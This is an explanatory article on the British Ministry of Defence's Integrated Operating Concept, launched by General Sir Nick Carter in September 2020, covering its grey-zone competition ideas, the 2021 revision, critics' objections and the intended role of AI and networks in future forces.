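# General Sir Nick Carter's Integrated Operating Concept and his September 2020 launch speech

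## What was the Integrated Operating Concept, and why was it launched in September 2020?

The Integrated Operating Concept was the British Ministry of Defence's account of how the country should use its armed forces against rivals who attack by means short of war, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and hired fighters. General Sir Nick Carter launched it on 30 September 2020. Carter was Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the British armed forces, from June 2018 to November 2021. The ministry revised the concept in August 2021 and withdrew it in June 2025.

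The launch was an hour-long online event at Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London. Defence Secretary Ben Wallace was to introduce Carter, and General David Petraeus, who had commanded American and allied forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, was to chair, according to Policy Exchange's advance notice, *Future Defence* (2020). The think tank's live post, carried by the trade news site Army Technology, named both men in those roles. In *UK Military Chief Launches Integrated Operating Concept* (2020), Forces News quoted Wallace describing the concept as the way Britain would conduct modern warfare "both above and below the threshold", meaning the point at which a hostile act would bring a military response.

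On the same day, the Ministry of Defence published a short illustrated document, *Introducing the Integrated Operating Concept* (2020). Its central idea was that Britain should set the pace of events abroad rather than keep its forces at home waiting for a crisis. The speech and the document share whole passages but differ in important places, and the August 2021 revision differs from both.

### What an operating concept is

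Armed forces write a concept when they face a problem for which they have no doctrine, or for which their doctrine no longer works. The concept describes how forces might operate to solve the problem, in enough detail to test by experiment. If the idea passes those tests, the ministry turns it into doctrine, which is "considered thought on the best way of doing things now". These definitions come from the Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022). Doctrine guides a commander in using the forces at hand, while a concept can also influence which forces and equipment the country buys next.

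A concept does not come with funding. That is set in a budget, which should follow from a defence review in which ministers decide what they want the forces for. Carter described this sequence to the House of Commons Defence Committee in July 2020, in *Work of the Chief of Defence Staff* (2020). Air Marshal Edward Stringer, whose staff wrote the Integrated Operating Concept, acknowledged a standing complaint that such concepts "do not readily translate into costed options on today's spreadsheet". He did so in *Thoughts on the future from the recent past…* (2026), an essay he first sent to government officials in August 2020.

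Both versions of the concept end by calling for a change in how Britain structured its forces. Britain had traditionally built them for war and adapted them for other tasks. The ministry now wanted most of them built for constant activity short of war, with some kept ready for war itself. Anyone in the army, navy or air force who read that passage would have seen that it affected their own equipment. Wallace therefore went too far when he wrote, in a quotation printed in the revised version, the Ministry of Defence's *Integrated Operating Concept* (2021), that the concept "is not about what capabilities or structures we require".

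### Who wrote it, and why it came out when it did

Stringer, director-general of joint force development from 2018 to 2021, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that "it was my organisation which wrote the integrated operating concept" (*Defence concepts and capabilities*, 2022). His command included the Defence Academy and the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's in-house body for thinking about future war. The ministry set up the centre in 1998 and gave it its present name in 2006, according to *The politics of future war* (Morgan-Owen and Gould, 2022), a study of how the British military uses predictions about warfare. Stringer told the committee that when he took the job, defence lacked a "theory of winning", meaning a worked-out and regularly updated account of how British forces would stay ahead of an opponent. The concept was part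 of his staff's attempt to supply one.

The ideas behind the concept predated the document. Morgan-Owen and Gould quote Carter, then head of the army, in 2015 describing the state of the world as "constant competition". Stringer wrote that by August 2020 the ministry had spent a year testing and endorsing the concept. Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, wrote in RUSI's *A Post Mortem of a Disintegrated Review* (2021) that the concept was finished in spring 2020. The ministry then held it back until the autumn. On 7 July, Carter told MPs on the Defence Committee that the ministry would publish the concept "shortly" and outlined its main distinction, between operating all the time and fighting a war.

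The concept was launched in autumn because of the government's calendar. Ministers were preparing the Integrated Review, a single review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. They expected to finish it in the second half of November, according to Defense News in *Britain unveils new operating concept for a 'fundamental transformation in the military'* (2020), but it did not appear until March 2021. Carter had presented his July remarks to MPs as deductions for the military's contribution to that review. Launching the concept at the end of September put the chiefs' argument before the public about two months before the expected decisions.

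The concept shaped the armed services' proposals for the review before it had done much to persuade the people who would decide on them. Watling found that the army, navy and air force had taken the concept as guidance and had largely completed their proposals by July 2020, before the small drafting team in 10 Downing Street had given them any substantive direction. Stringer's organisation had little contact with that team. He told the Lords that it was "rather marginal" to the review, apart from papers it wrote for Carter, some of which reached John Bew, the historian who led the drafting.

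Morgan-Owen and Gould offer a less flattering explanation of why the military publishes such documents. Since the government created the National Security Council in 2010, the ministry has had to compete with other departments for a role in security policy. Predictions about future war help it do so because few outsiders can challenge them. Morgan-Owen and Gould point to Carter's own record. In 2015 he welcomed plans for an army "war-fighting division", a large armoured formation, as right for a world in which the threat from other states had grown. Five years later he was arguing that some industrial-age equipment had to go. They think trouble with armoured-vehicle programmes and the government's wish for a more global, high-technology force explain his shift better than any change in warfare does. They also doubt that such concepts drive purchases or reorganisation.

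Watling's chronology counts at least partly against that last doubt, since the services did build their bids on the concept. Carter was also talking about constant competition in 2015, which makes it hard to argue that he invented the central idea for the review. Their case is stronger on the armour. Carter's general view of the world had stayed fairly steady, but his view of what the army needed had changed a great deal, in a way that suited a ministry short of money.

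### The "2025" in the title and the revision of 2021

The body of the September 2020 document gives the full name as the Integrated Operating Concept 2025. Stringer explained that the number referred to Joint Force 2025, the force that the government had planned in its 2015 defence review and was still trying to pay for, and not to a date by which everything would change. The concept was a blueprint for using that force, and some of it was already in practice. Stringer cited new plans for the special forces and for the Royal Marines, whose planners had written them alongside the concept. In the 2020 document, the Ministry of Defence promised a successor, the Integrated Operating Concept 2030, for the force beyond 2030. Stringer's staff had also written a more speculative Future Operating Concept, which the ministry kept internal.

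According to its web page, the government first published the *Integrated Operating Concept* (2020) on 30 September 2020 and later added an updated version. That version, dated August 2021, no longer has "2025" in its title, though the file name still does. By then, the Command Paper of March 2021, the government's plan for the forces after the Integrated Review, had superseded the force that "2025" referred to. The promised successor was also renamed the Future Operating Concept.

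Much of the 2021 text repeats the first version word for word. The Ministry of Defence added a foreword in the names of the service chiefs, replaced "persistent competition" with "strategic competition" and changed many "adversaries" to "rivals". The 2020 document had called warfighting a last resort without defining it. The revision described it as a contest between the regular armed forces of states, and added several paragraphs on how a conventional conflict might turn nuclear. The 2020 document did not mention China, referring only to "resurgent and developing powers", but the revision included a case study of a hacking campaign that Britain and its allies attributed to a group working for China's Ministry of State Security.

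### Carter's account of the threat

China was prominent from the start of the speech. In *Chief of the Defence Staff, General Sir Nick Carter launches the Integrated Operating Concept* (2020), Carter began by claiming that authoritarian states see one continuous, mainly political struggle, whereas Western states separate peace from war. Authoritarian states therefore use military and other tools together. He called their strategy "political warfare", which he said aimed to break a society's will and cohesion through attacks too small to provoke a military response. Open societies are vulnerable to such attacks and hard to defend without damaging the freedoms at stake.

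He then explained that rivals had arrived at this approach by watching Western forces fight for thirty years, from the Gulf War of 1991 through Bosnia and Kosovo to Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya. They saw that Western air power could reach deep into a country, and that Western governments preferred to strike from a distance to avoid risking their own people. They also saw that casualties, cost and long campaigns wore down public support.

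According to Carter, rivals drew practical lessons from this. They learned to absorb air strikes and built "anti-access" defences, meaning missiles and sensors that keep an opponent's ships and aircraft at a distance. To hit back, they bought long-range missiles, improved their submarine forces and combined electronic jamming, drone swarms and massed firepower to destroy armoured vehicles. They also invested in space and cyber because Western forces depend on satellite positioning and digital networks.

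Most of Carter's examples of action below the threshold were Russian. He cited cyberattacks on Ukraine's financial and energy sectors in 2017 and on the international chemical weapons watchdog in 2018, and the St Petersburg "troll farm" that spread division abroad through social media. He also described the Wagner Group, a private military company through which Moscow could prop up friendly governments, extract resources and gain bases while denying involvement. He cited an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that such operations were under way in 30 countries. He said Russia had also used Ukraine and Syria as "battle laboratories" to develop tactics and harden its soldiers.

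Carter drew his account of China largely from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, which described the world's largest naval battle force, a growing stock of missiles and an expanding military presence overseas. He also mentioned the Strategic Support Force, a branch of the Chinese military created to dominate space and cyber. He said Chinese military writings presented the blurred line between peace and war as an opportunity, because soldiers could pass off their activities as civilian. He then turned to "lawfare", the use of law and legal institutions to gain a strategic advantage over states that feel bound by them.

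From this he concluded that none of Britain's rivals "can afford to go to war as we define it", so they aimed to win below that threshold. The danger he saw was that a confrontation in a crowded region such as the eastern Mediterranean or the Horn of Africa could escalate through miscalculation, at a time when most arms control treaties had lapsed.

The sentence about affording war is the boldest in the speech, and Carter gave no argument for it. He did not say whether the obstacle was money, casualties or the risk of nuclear escalation. In July he had told the Defence Committee only that "nobody wants to breach" the threshold, which describes a present preference that a government could change, whereas being unable to afford war is a constraint. His evidence supports the weaker claim about preferences. Cyberattacks and deniable mercenaries suggest a preference for gains short of war, but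 a state that builds the world's largest battle fleet, or sends its soldiers to Syria to gain combat experience, is also acquiring the means to fight a large war.

Neither version of the document contains the sentence. In the 2020 text, the ministry warned that the enemy usually "ensures that we don't get a choice" about which war to fight, and quoted a remark it attributed to Trotsky, that war may take an interest in people who take none in it. Carter also hedged later in the speech, saying that a credible ability to fight a war remained essential to deterring one. But a listener who accepted the bolder claim had good reason to think Britain could safely give more weight to competition short of war.

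### The three ideas

Carter proposed three ideas in response to the threat. The first was to distinguish "operating" from "warfighting", so that Britain would use its forces continuously, at home and abroad, to frustrate rivals below the threshold of war, and keep war between states as a last resort. The second was to integrate forces at sea, on land, in the air, in space and in cyberspace so that they worked as one, and far more closely with allies and the rest of government. The third was to modernise by giving up some ageing "sunset" equipment to make room for "sunrise" capabilities built around data and networks.

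## What did Carter mean by competing below the threshold of war?

For Carter, competing meant keeping the armed forces in constant use against rivals. Much of this work is peaceful, such as training another country's army, but some of it is violent. Officials and critics often call the space where it happens the grey zone. Strategic Command's *Getting to grips with grey zone conflict* (2021) explains the name with a metaphor in which a peaceful act is white, a clearly hostile one that could count as an act of war is black, and anything in between is grey.

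### Forces built to operate

The concept's central reversal was that Britain would build most of its forces to operate and adapt them for war when necessary. The Ministry of Defence wrote in both versions that it would do this at "graduated readiness", meaning some units would need longer notice than others. The forces kept mainly for warfighting would include the Reserve, the part-time branch of the services. The ministry gave no proportions and named no regular units, so readers could not tell how much of the army, navy or air force would change.

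Carter did not spell out this reversal in his speech. He said the forces should be "much more in use rather than dedicated solely for contingency" and must be able to adapt to fight a war. The document called for the forces to be built differently, but a listener could have taken his words as a call to use them more.

Operating can include combat, which Carter said might happen in joint operations with partners against violent extremists. The 2021 definition of warfighting excludes such combat because it covers only contests between states' regular forces. The Ministry of Defence added that warfighting is often long and unrestrained, and in its extreme form uses all of a state's resources. Under the 2021 definition, Britain's years of fighting the Taliban in Helmand would count as operating below the threshold of war, though the soldiers involved would call it war.

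### The fifth "C"

British deterrence thinking rested on four Cs: comprehension, credibility, capability and communication. Roughly, a state has to understand its rival, make the rival believe it would act, have the forces to do so, and make clear what would provoke a response. Carter and the ministry added a fifth, competition.

The Integrated Operating Concept identifies a gap in the older model of deterrence. A threat of war may deter an invasion, but few people would believe a threat to go to war over a hacked bank or a false story on social media. A rival can therefore collect small gains at that level without ever testing the threat. It may also make one quick gain, a fait accompli, and leave the defender to accept the loss or start a war to reverse it. The Ministry of Defence used Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as its example in both versions of the concept, and in 2021 it added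 a case study describing how soldiers in unmarked clothing posed as local militia while Russia organised protests and denied involvement.

Carter went further, arguing that Britain must compete below the threshold "in order to deter war", but he did not explain how competing would deter it. Stringer came closer with the example of the Baltic. Planners used to debate how an amphibious or airborne force would fight its way into a region. Under the new plans for the special forces and the Royal Marines, British units would already be there, working with regional allies and backed by cyber and electronic warfare. Stringer expected a rival to become less sure that its propaganda would split the alliance, or that its missiles would keep reinforcements out. Daily activity could plausibly deter war in this way, but only where Britain has already placed forces.

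Jack Watling of RUSI objected to this way of thinking in *We Need to Relearn How to do Deterrence*, a commentary written shortly after Iran's 2019 missile strike on Saudi Arabia. He argued that people had begun to talk about deterrence as something forces do, when it is an effect on an opponent's mind. The fifth C, competition, is open to the same objection because it is an activity, while the first four are conditions that must be met for a rival to hold back. A country can compete energetically without changing anyone's mind.

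### Protect, engage, constrain

The documents divide operating into three functions, which Carter did not list in his speech. One of them, Protect, covers the defence of Britain and its overseas territories. It includes guarding infrastructure, keeping a nuclear-armed submarine always at sea, countering intrusions by air, sea or computer network, and helping the civil authorities with terrorism and emergencies. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence added the pandemic as an example of how the forces could help at home. It also argued that a society able to withstand disinformation and disruption deters attacks by making them less likely to work, which strategists call deterrence by denial.

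The "engage" function means keeping people and equipment abroad to gain influence, reassure allies and learn what is going on. It includes defence attachés, stockpiles, exercises and training missions, which also give partner countries an alternative to what rivals offer. It also includes talking to rivals, so that neither side misjudges the other. The Ministry of Defence's example is an annual American-led exercise in North and West Africa, in which more than 1,500 people from over 30 countries trained to fight violent extremist groups.

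Constrain is the most aggressive of the three. British troops might accompany a partner's soldiers on an attack as well as train them. The navy might sail through waters that a rival claims, to show that Britain rejects the claim. Britain could also contest the cyber domain to protect its networks, and use covert action to influence how an adversary behaves. The ministry also wanted to deny opponents "escalation dominance", the ability to raise the stakes beyond what the other side can match.

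In September 2020, the Ministry of Defence wrote that constrain "will involve the use of force". In August 2021 it changed "will" to "may". The later wording fits the examples better, since a warship can sail through disputed waters without firing. It also matches what Carter said about combat at the launch. Both versions, however, warn that constrain operations "may well involve combat operations", so the change was smaller than it looks. The revision added that Britain would adjust the intensity of this activity according to its relations with the rival concerned. It mostly uses the word "rivals", which suits that approach because Britain also trades and negotiates with some of these countries. The word "adversaries" still appears, even in the conclusion.

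Warfighting takes place above the threshold, beyond the three functions of protecting, engaging and constraining. In 2020, the Ministry of Defence asked for a compelling "Theory of Winning" to guide it. In the revision, the ministry dropped that phrase and said that British forces at war should seek decisive results at longer range, use a different mix of people and machines, and constantly look for chances to bring the fighting back below the threshold on good terms. They would have to continue the other three functions during the war.

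### Several ladders at once

Strategists have long pictured escalation as a ladder, with each rung more dangerous than the last. Carter thought a commander should be able to move up and down several ladders, "as if it were a spider's web". In his one example, Britain might constrain a rival in cyberspace to protect critical national infrastructure at sea.

Carter did not elaborate on his example. If, for instance, a rival's ships were loitering over the undersea cables that carry Britain's internet traffic, sending a frigate to drive them off would risk a collision or an exchange of fire. Britain could instead put pressure on the rival's government by disrupting a computer network it values, and stop when the ships left. Both versions of the ministry's document give a different example, cyber action to protect infrastructure in space. The purpose in each case was to give Britain options besides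 matching an opponent's move or ignoring it.

The other side may misread the message. It would learn nothing if it failed to connect its network trouble with its ships, and it might escalate if it took the trouble for the start of a larger attack.

In the 2021 revision, the Ministry of Defence warned that confrontations in space and cyberspace could escalate. It wrote that some states were building nuclear weapons into their military strategies and threatening to use them earlier in a conflict, to gain an advantage in a conventional war. It added that conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share warning, surveillance and communications systems. A limited attack on a satellite could therefore look like an attempt to blind a nuclear force, and each side might have a reason to strike first. The ministry proposed getting better at detecting and attributing attacks, and practising responses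 with NATO and across government. The revision kept the example of cyber action to protect something in space, a page before this warning, but the ministry did not apply the warning to it.

### Activity and purpose

Several military readers doubted that the concept was as new as the ministry claimed. Sarah Chubb, a researcher retired from the Royal Air Force, challenged it in *The Integrated Operating Concept Isn’t Very Good* on Wavell Room, a website for debate about the British military. She wrote that British troops in Estonia and aircrews in Romania already understood the difference between operating and warfighting. She argued that forward presence was also old, citing two centuries of Royal Navy deployments and the British Army of the Rhine, which was stationed in West Germany during the Cold War. She asked why, if Britain was already operating, this had not produced the results the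 ministry now called critical.

That last question is a good one, and the ministry did not answer it in either version. Her historical point is a weaker objection to the reversal, because although the army in Germany was stationed forward, Britain had built it to fight a Soviet invasion, which is the older way of designing a force.

The blogger Sir Humphrey complained that the concept was "long on buzzwords [and] short on evidenced examples", and asked how it differed in practice from past campaigns. Steve Maguire, a serving army officer, quoted the remark in Wavell Room's *The Integrated Operating Concept*, published in February 2021. The complaint was fair to the 2020 document, which mentioned Crimea, Syria and Iraq only in passing. The revision has proper case studies, but the one on the African exercise gives the number of participants and makes general claims about the benefits, without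 evidence that extremist groups lost ground.

Maguire wanted the concept to replace Britain's existing deterrence doctrine, so that the country could target particular kinds of behaviour instead of trying to deter "Russia" as a whole. But he found much more in it about how to campaign than about what the campaigns were for, and warned that activity could become its own goal. The army had earlier paired brigades with regions of the world and sent them to build relationships there, and Maguire wrote that without strategic direction, the engagement became an end in itself. The army's doctrine had at least called for data to measure results, and he found no equivalent in the concept.

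Maguire also feared that the engage and constrain functions would be hard to tell apart. Britain was about to send an aircraft carrier and its escorts to the Indo-Pacific, mainly to work with partners, but China might see the voyage as an attempt to constrain it. He recalled Able Archer, a Cold War NATO exercise that the Soviet Union nearly mistook for preparations for a real attack. He wanted planners to judge each deployment's effects on friends and opponents separately. The ministry had presented the overlap between the functions as a strength, because one action could serve several ends. Maguire's test would keep that benefit while making planners consider how opponents might see the action.

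Maguire's third complaint was that the ministry was "talking to itself". The concept depended on diplomats, trade officials and the intelligence agencies, yet no other department took part in the launch. Britain already had a scheme for combining departments' efforts under the National Security Council, called fusion doctrine, and Maguire could not see why it needed both. He wanted the council to adopt the concept for the whole government, and predicted that the concept would otherwise be forgotten. This matters especially for Carter's idea of competition, because the armed forces can do little to prevent most of the attacks he described, such as disinformation and the hacking of banks.

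### Permission and accountability

A force that acts continuously needs continuing permission to do so. An early commentary from the Australian Army Research Centre, *Emerging Threats and Opportunities (The UK Integrated Operating Concept)*, took competing below the threshold to imply that Britain was willing to use grey-zone tactics itself. It asked what policy, mandate and legal authority would cover actions "that may test the traditional limits of statecraft". In the British text, that phrase describes how Britain would communicate its actions, not the actions themselves, but the question is still reasonable because "constrain" includes covert activity. The commentary also said that the language of a "total" national enterprise seemed to challenge the usual relationship between soldiers and civilians, though it noted that British forces had been helping the civil authorities at home for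 about a century.

International law raised a similar difficulty. Juliet Skingsley, then a research fellow at the think tank Chatham House, called for an examination of how the military should operate under international law (*Countering Threats Below the Threshold of War*, 2020). The Ministry of Defence had said in both versions of the concept that respect for the rules of war was a strength to protect, and also that Britain's legal and ethical framework needed updating, but it did not say which rules it wanted to change. In 2021, the ministry added that securing "political and policy permissions" would be vital to engagement, without saying who would grant them.

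Two days after the launch, Joe Glenton criticised the plan from the anti-war left in *Top UK generals lay out their plans for permanent covert global warfare* (2020), an article for the news site The Canary. He pointed out that governments by convention refuse to comment on the kind of operations the generals wanted to expand, and that freedom of information law already exempts most of them. The headline overstates the case, because defence attachés, training exercises and help during a pandemic are neither covert nor warfare. But his objection about accountability is sound. The concept has no end date, allows for secret action and combat, and does not mention Parliament in either version.

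### Who sets the threshold?

The most searching criticism, in *Necessary Heresies* (Bronk and Watling, 2021), concerned the threshold itself. Justin Bronk, who studies air power at RUSI, and Watling edited this short book in RUSI's Whitehall Papers series on defence to challenge ideas that they thought years of repetition had turned into official truths. Their main target was Carter's claim, in a lecture at RUSI in December 2020, that Britain's rivals "seek to win without resorting to war".

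Bronk and Watling replied that those rivals had been fighting openly. Russia had used conventional force to seize territory from Georgia and Ukraine, and China had done the same in Ladakh, on its disputed border with India. They cited the bombardment of Ukrainian troops at Zelenopillya in 2014 and the long battle for Donetsk airport, both in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, and called it indefensible to suggest that such actions fell short of warfighting. They also attributed the rivals' coercive power to conventional forces rather than technology. Early in 2021, Russia put pressure on Ukraine by massing more than 100,000 troops near the border. China's maritime militia could bully neighbouring countries because they feared the Chinese navy behind it.

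Some of these examples are stronger than others. In the deadliest clash in Ladakh, in June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones, which looks like two nuclear powers trying to avoid a war. Georgia and the Donbas are much harder to reconcile with Carter's claim. In both places, Russian regulars fought the regular forces of another state, which meets the ministry's own 2021 definition of warfighting. Carter could still say that no rival had attacked Britain or a NATO ally in this way, but that is a narrower claim, and it raises the question of what was holding them back.

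In his chapter of the book, RUSI researcher Sidharth Kaushal argued that no type of action is inherently below the threshold. A cyberattack might bring a military response, while open fighting might bring none if the victim is too frightened to retaliate. The defender's willingness to escalate determines where the threshold lies. States often resort to grey-zone methods, which tend to be inefficient, because the defender's conventional forces have made better ones too dangerous. A government should therefore decide which acts it will respond to and make sure its opponents know.

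Watling's earlier commentary gives some examples. In November 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian jet that had entered its airspace for seconds. In 2018, American forces in Syria fired on advancing Wagner Group fighters, causing hundreds of casualties by Watling's count. Russia did not retaliate militarily either time, and he reported that its incursions declined. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, chose not to accuse Iran explicitly of the 2019 missile strike because it expected to suffer more than Iran from any escalation. Watling understated the consequences for Turkey, since Russia imposed trade sanctions on it afterwards. The cases still support Kaushal's point that a defender can move the threshold.

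If Kaushal is right, a country that neglects its fighting forces to compete in the grey zone will make the grey zone larger and more violent. In *Global Britain in the grey zone*, Rauta and Monaghan (2021) asked whether Britain was heading that way under the Integrated Review, which had adopted the idea of deterring rivals mainly through "persistent engagement" below the threshold. They asked whether putting engagement first meant that conventional deterrence came second, and why the United States and Australia had chosen the opposite order. They also thought Britain should first have decided which low-level attacks it was prepared to tolerate, since no government can counter all of them.

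Carter had an answer in principle, since he had called a credible willingness to fight "an essential part of the ability to operate". Both versions of the document repeat the sentence, and the service chiefs wrote in their 2021 foreword that the ability to fight a war was fundamental to Britain's credibility. General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith, then head of the army, made almost the same point as Kaushal. Rauta and Monaghan quote him as saying that competitors operate below the threshold "precisely because we maintain one".

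The generals and their critics agreed about what kept rivals below the threshold but differed over how to build the forces to keep them there. The concept created a weakness by relying on forces designed to operate and then adapted for war at graduated readiness, which would need time. A fait accompli succeeds because it is quick, and an opponent planning a sudden seizure would try to deny them that time. Britain would have to rely on units already in place and those kept ready for warfighting, and the ministry did not say how many of either there would be.

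## Which capabilities were "sunset" and "sunrise", and what was AI meant to do?

Carter wanted the forces to move "from an industrial age of platforms to an information age of systems". A platform is a vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries sensors or weapons, and an industrial-age force relies on each one to find, choose and attack its own targets. In his August 2020 essay, Stringer argued that this reliance had left Britain with machines that were "ever more expensive, and so ever fewer". A system divides the work among many machines and people on a network, so a small drone can find a target for a missile launcher a hundred miles away.

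### Hiding and finding

The argument for the change starts with sensors. In both versions of the concept, the Ministry of Defence expected private, commercial and military data, "crunched at speed by artificial intelligence", to make a present-day force extremely hard to hide anywhere in the world. An enemy that found a force could then attack it with many cheap weapons. The ministry imagined coordinated swarms of munitions, perhaps arriving at hypersonic speed or from space, overwhelming defences already weakened by a cyberattack. The likely targets were crewed platforms that Britain "cannot replace and can ill afford to lose".

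Carter summed this up as "a competition between hiding and finding". The advantage goes to the side that conceals itself, finds the other and passes the information on fastest.

He then said that some industrial-age capabilities would have to "meet their sunset to create the space" for sunrise ones, presumably meaning money and people. The documents define a sunset capability as one that the forces could use for a while but that would become too vulnerable or redundant in battle. The need to free resources can conflict with that definition, because a ministry short of money may want to retire equipment that would still fight well. Neither the speech nor either version of the document names a platform to scrap.

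The documents do not name sunrise equipment either. They give ten traits of the force Britain would need after 2030, several of them about avoiding detection. Its equipment would be smaller and faster, give up some armour for mobility, rely more on stealth, and use electronic warfare and deception. The force would mix crewed, uncrewed and autonomous platforms and link them through a "combat cloud", a shared store of battlefield data and computing power. Open technical standards would let engineers add new equipment quickly. The force would also have weapons that hit targets beyond the line of sight and more ways to disable enemy equipment without killing, and it would use much less fossil fuel. The Ministry of Defence kept all ten traits in 2021, with small additions.

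Some of the traits conflict. A radio that shares data also emits a signal that an enemy can locate, so a force that is always connected is easier to find. Stringer saw this problem and put "digital deception" on his list of subjects for experiment. The ministry did not discuss the problem in either version of the concept.

### One target, from sensor to weapon

Carter said a "digital backbone" would connect all "sensors, effectors and deciders". Effectors are weapons and other means of acting on an opponent, such as jammers. The fullest account of how this would work is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Multi-Domain Integration*, a November 2020 concept note that builds on the Integrated Operating Concept. British forces already worked "jointly", meaning that headquarters coordinated the army, navy and air force across a campaign. Under multi-domain integration, small units would also draw on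 capabilities from the other domains.

The ministry wanted AI to process sensor data because there would be more than people could read, and machine learning could find patterns "where previously there was only noise". For example, if an enemy warship approached a coast that British troops were defending, a satellite might photograph it, a listening post might pick up its radar, and someone on a fishing boat might post a picture online. Software would compare these reports with earlier sightings and mark the ship as probably hostile. Analysts would then work out what the ship was doing and what it might do next.

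The backbone carries their assessment to the commander, allies and other government departments. Software suggests some options. An enemy warship's crew, for example, expects attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, but the ministry thought it would be less ready for long-range missiles fired from land while its satellite navigation was being jammed. The commander chooses that combination, the backbone sends the ship's position to a missile battery and a jamming unit, and the sensors track the result. For simple, fast-moving situations, the ministry foresaw linking sensors directly to weapons.

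The sequence would not always be quick. Defence shares control of offensive cyber operations, so a commander who preferred a cyberattack might need another department's agreement. The ministry said the whole idea would fail unless other departments were willing to integrate, which it called a critical assumption. It also warned against always acting as fast as possible, since an opponent under pressure needs time to change course.

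A more basic, technical obstacle is that an air defence system normally accepts data only from its own radars and in its own format, as Justin Bronk and Sam Cranny-Evans explained in RUSI's *Building the Capacity to Conduct Joint All-Domain Operations (JADO)* (2022). A network that lets any sensor guide any weapon has to make each system's data usable by all the others. In its first Project Convergence trials, in 2020, the US Army cut the average time between detecting a target and firing from 14 minutes to a few seconds, but also found that many American systems could not exchange data in compatible forms.

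The ministry admitted in its note that the full vision was "not possible with current means" and would need technical leaps and major investment. It did not try to describe what technical form the digital backbone would take. Carter's speech contained no such warning, so a listener could have thought Britain knew how to build the backbone.

### What the documents wanted from AI

The published text of Carter's speech does not refer to artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons, and the only drones it mentions belong to Britain's rivals. In the 2020 version of the Integrated Operating Concept, however, AI sifts sensor data and, together with cloud and quantum computing, makes possible "an entirely new way of warfare". The ministry expected a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems to bring a step change in lethality.

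In 2021 the ministry described data as central to information advantage, with AI as the means of applying it. It said that warfighting would need "a very different balance of human-machine teams", and it listed AI among the technologies that could cause miscalculation and rapid escalation. It did not explain what a human-machine team would consist of or which decisions a machine could make.

The note on multi-domain integration is more precise. Machines would handle limited tasks that depend on large amounts of data, while people made judgements and checked that decisions were legal and ethical. Commanders would have to understand why software recommended an option and notice when it was wrong. Even the most automated style of command would keep a "human-in-the-loop". The forces would also practise older methods in case the networks failed.

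The ministry described heavy automation as "high risk, high reward". An enemy might break into the system, or use similar software to predict what the British version would do. The ministry also thought AI could be relatively risky in a tense stand-off short of war, when nobody yet knows how the other side will interpret a message. Handling such stand-offs was a large part of British forces' role under the concept. By the ministry's reasoning, AI was therefore better suited to sifting data for these confrontations than to choosing Britain's next move.

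Stringer left open the legal question of giving AI and autonomy a part in controlling lethal force. Near the end of his essay, he listed it among the "complexities" that someone would have to consider. He also proposed experiments on AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Experiments can measure how often software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but they cannot settle who is responsible for such a mistake or how much human control the law should require.

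On 8 November 2020 Carter told Sky News that a future British army might number 120,000, and that 30,000 of those "might be robots, who knows?", as quoted in The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army*. He added that what the forces could achieve should matter more than their numbers. According to Gizmodo's *UK defense chief says army could have 30,000 robots*, only humans would be able to fire the robots' weapons.

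### How Stringer wanted to choose

Stringer's essay comes closest to offering a method for deciding what to retire. He began with the money, most of which Britain had already committed. Existing programmes tend to be favoured over future ones because their costs are known and they meet a current need. Debates about the aircraft carriers or the tank had also come to be argued between enthusiasts and sceptics, with little evidence on either side.

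Stringer proposed treating each large programme as a hypothesis about how the equipment could stay useful, and then testing it. The hypothesis for the carriers was that they could survive by carrying a mix of crewed and uncrewed weapons with much longer reach, because relying on crewed F-35 jets forced the ships to sail closer to the enemy. Stringer thought the main aircraft in the Future Combat Air System, the planned successor to the Typhoon fighter, should be uncrewed. He would have approved a crewed version only if the network worked and uncrewed technology was demonstrably not ready in time. On land, a digital turret on the existing Challenger 2 tank would help to show how far speed and reach could replace armour.

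All these hypotheses depended on networks that could move data under attack, so Stringer wanted to test the networks first. Once experiments had shown which programmes were sunrise and which were sunset, the ministry could accept risk in the sunset programmes to pay for the sunrise ones.

Stringer applied the method most boldly to surveillance. Human analysts can read only so much, so armed forces traditionally sent reconnaissance to look at particular places. Machine learning, by contrast, works better with more data. If AI could build a picture from public sources and many "cheap and cheerful" sensors, from submarines to satellites, Britain might not need a few expensive machines that can each be in only one place. Stringer named three programmes this would call into question: the E-7 radar aircraft, the Crowsnest radar carried by naval helicopters, and the army's Watchkeeper drone. Watchkeeper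 is uncrewed, so his objection was to scarce and expensive equipment, whether or not it carried people.

The hypothesis is stronger for some kinds of surveillance than for others. Satellite pictures and social media posts can show that a tank brigade has left its barracks. But an airborne radar also tracks aircraft and missiles from moment to moment, and cheap sensors would have to do the same to replace it. Bronk and Cranny-Evans, by contrast, put the E-7 among the sensors that Britain should connect first, alongside the F-35 and special forces teams, so that it could find targets for rocket launchers on land and air defence destroyers at sea.

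In his 2026 preface, Stringer described the essay as more definite than it was. He recalled that it "suggested cancelling some programmes" and regretted the money Britain might have saved. The 2020 text said that the need for the three programmes was in doubt "if the hypothesis is correct", which was a reason to run the experiment before cancelling anything.

### Swarms, jamming and numbers

*Necessary Heresies*, the RUSI book that disputed Carter's account of the grey zone, also attacked the technical claims. At its launch, RUSI called the book a "robust challenge" to several of the concept's key tenets.

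Bronk and Watling objected to the ministry's picture of hypersonic, self-coordinating swarms because those qualities largely exclude one another. A munition that can coordinate with others is expensive, making it hypersonic raises the price further, and few states could buy enough of them to form a swarm. In his chapter, Bronk accepted that swarming munitions and reusable drones would change air tactics, but denied that Britain could afford enough of them to replace combat aircraft on a large scale. He also compared the difficulty of mixed forces to that of driverless cars, since engineers find it easier to make automated vehicles behave safely around each other than around vehicles that people control.

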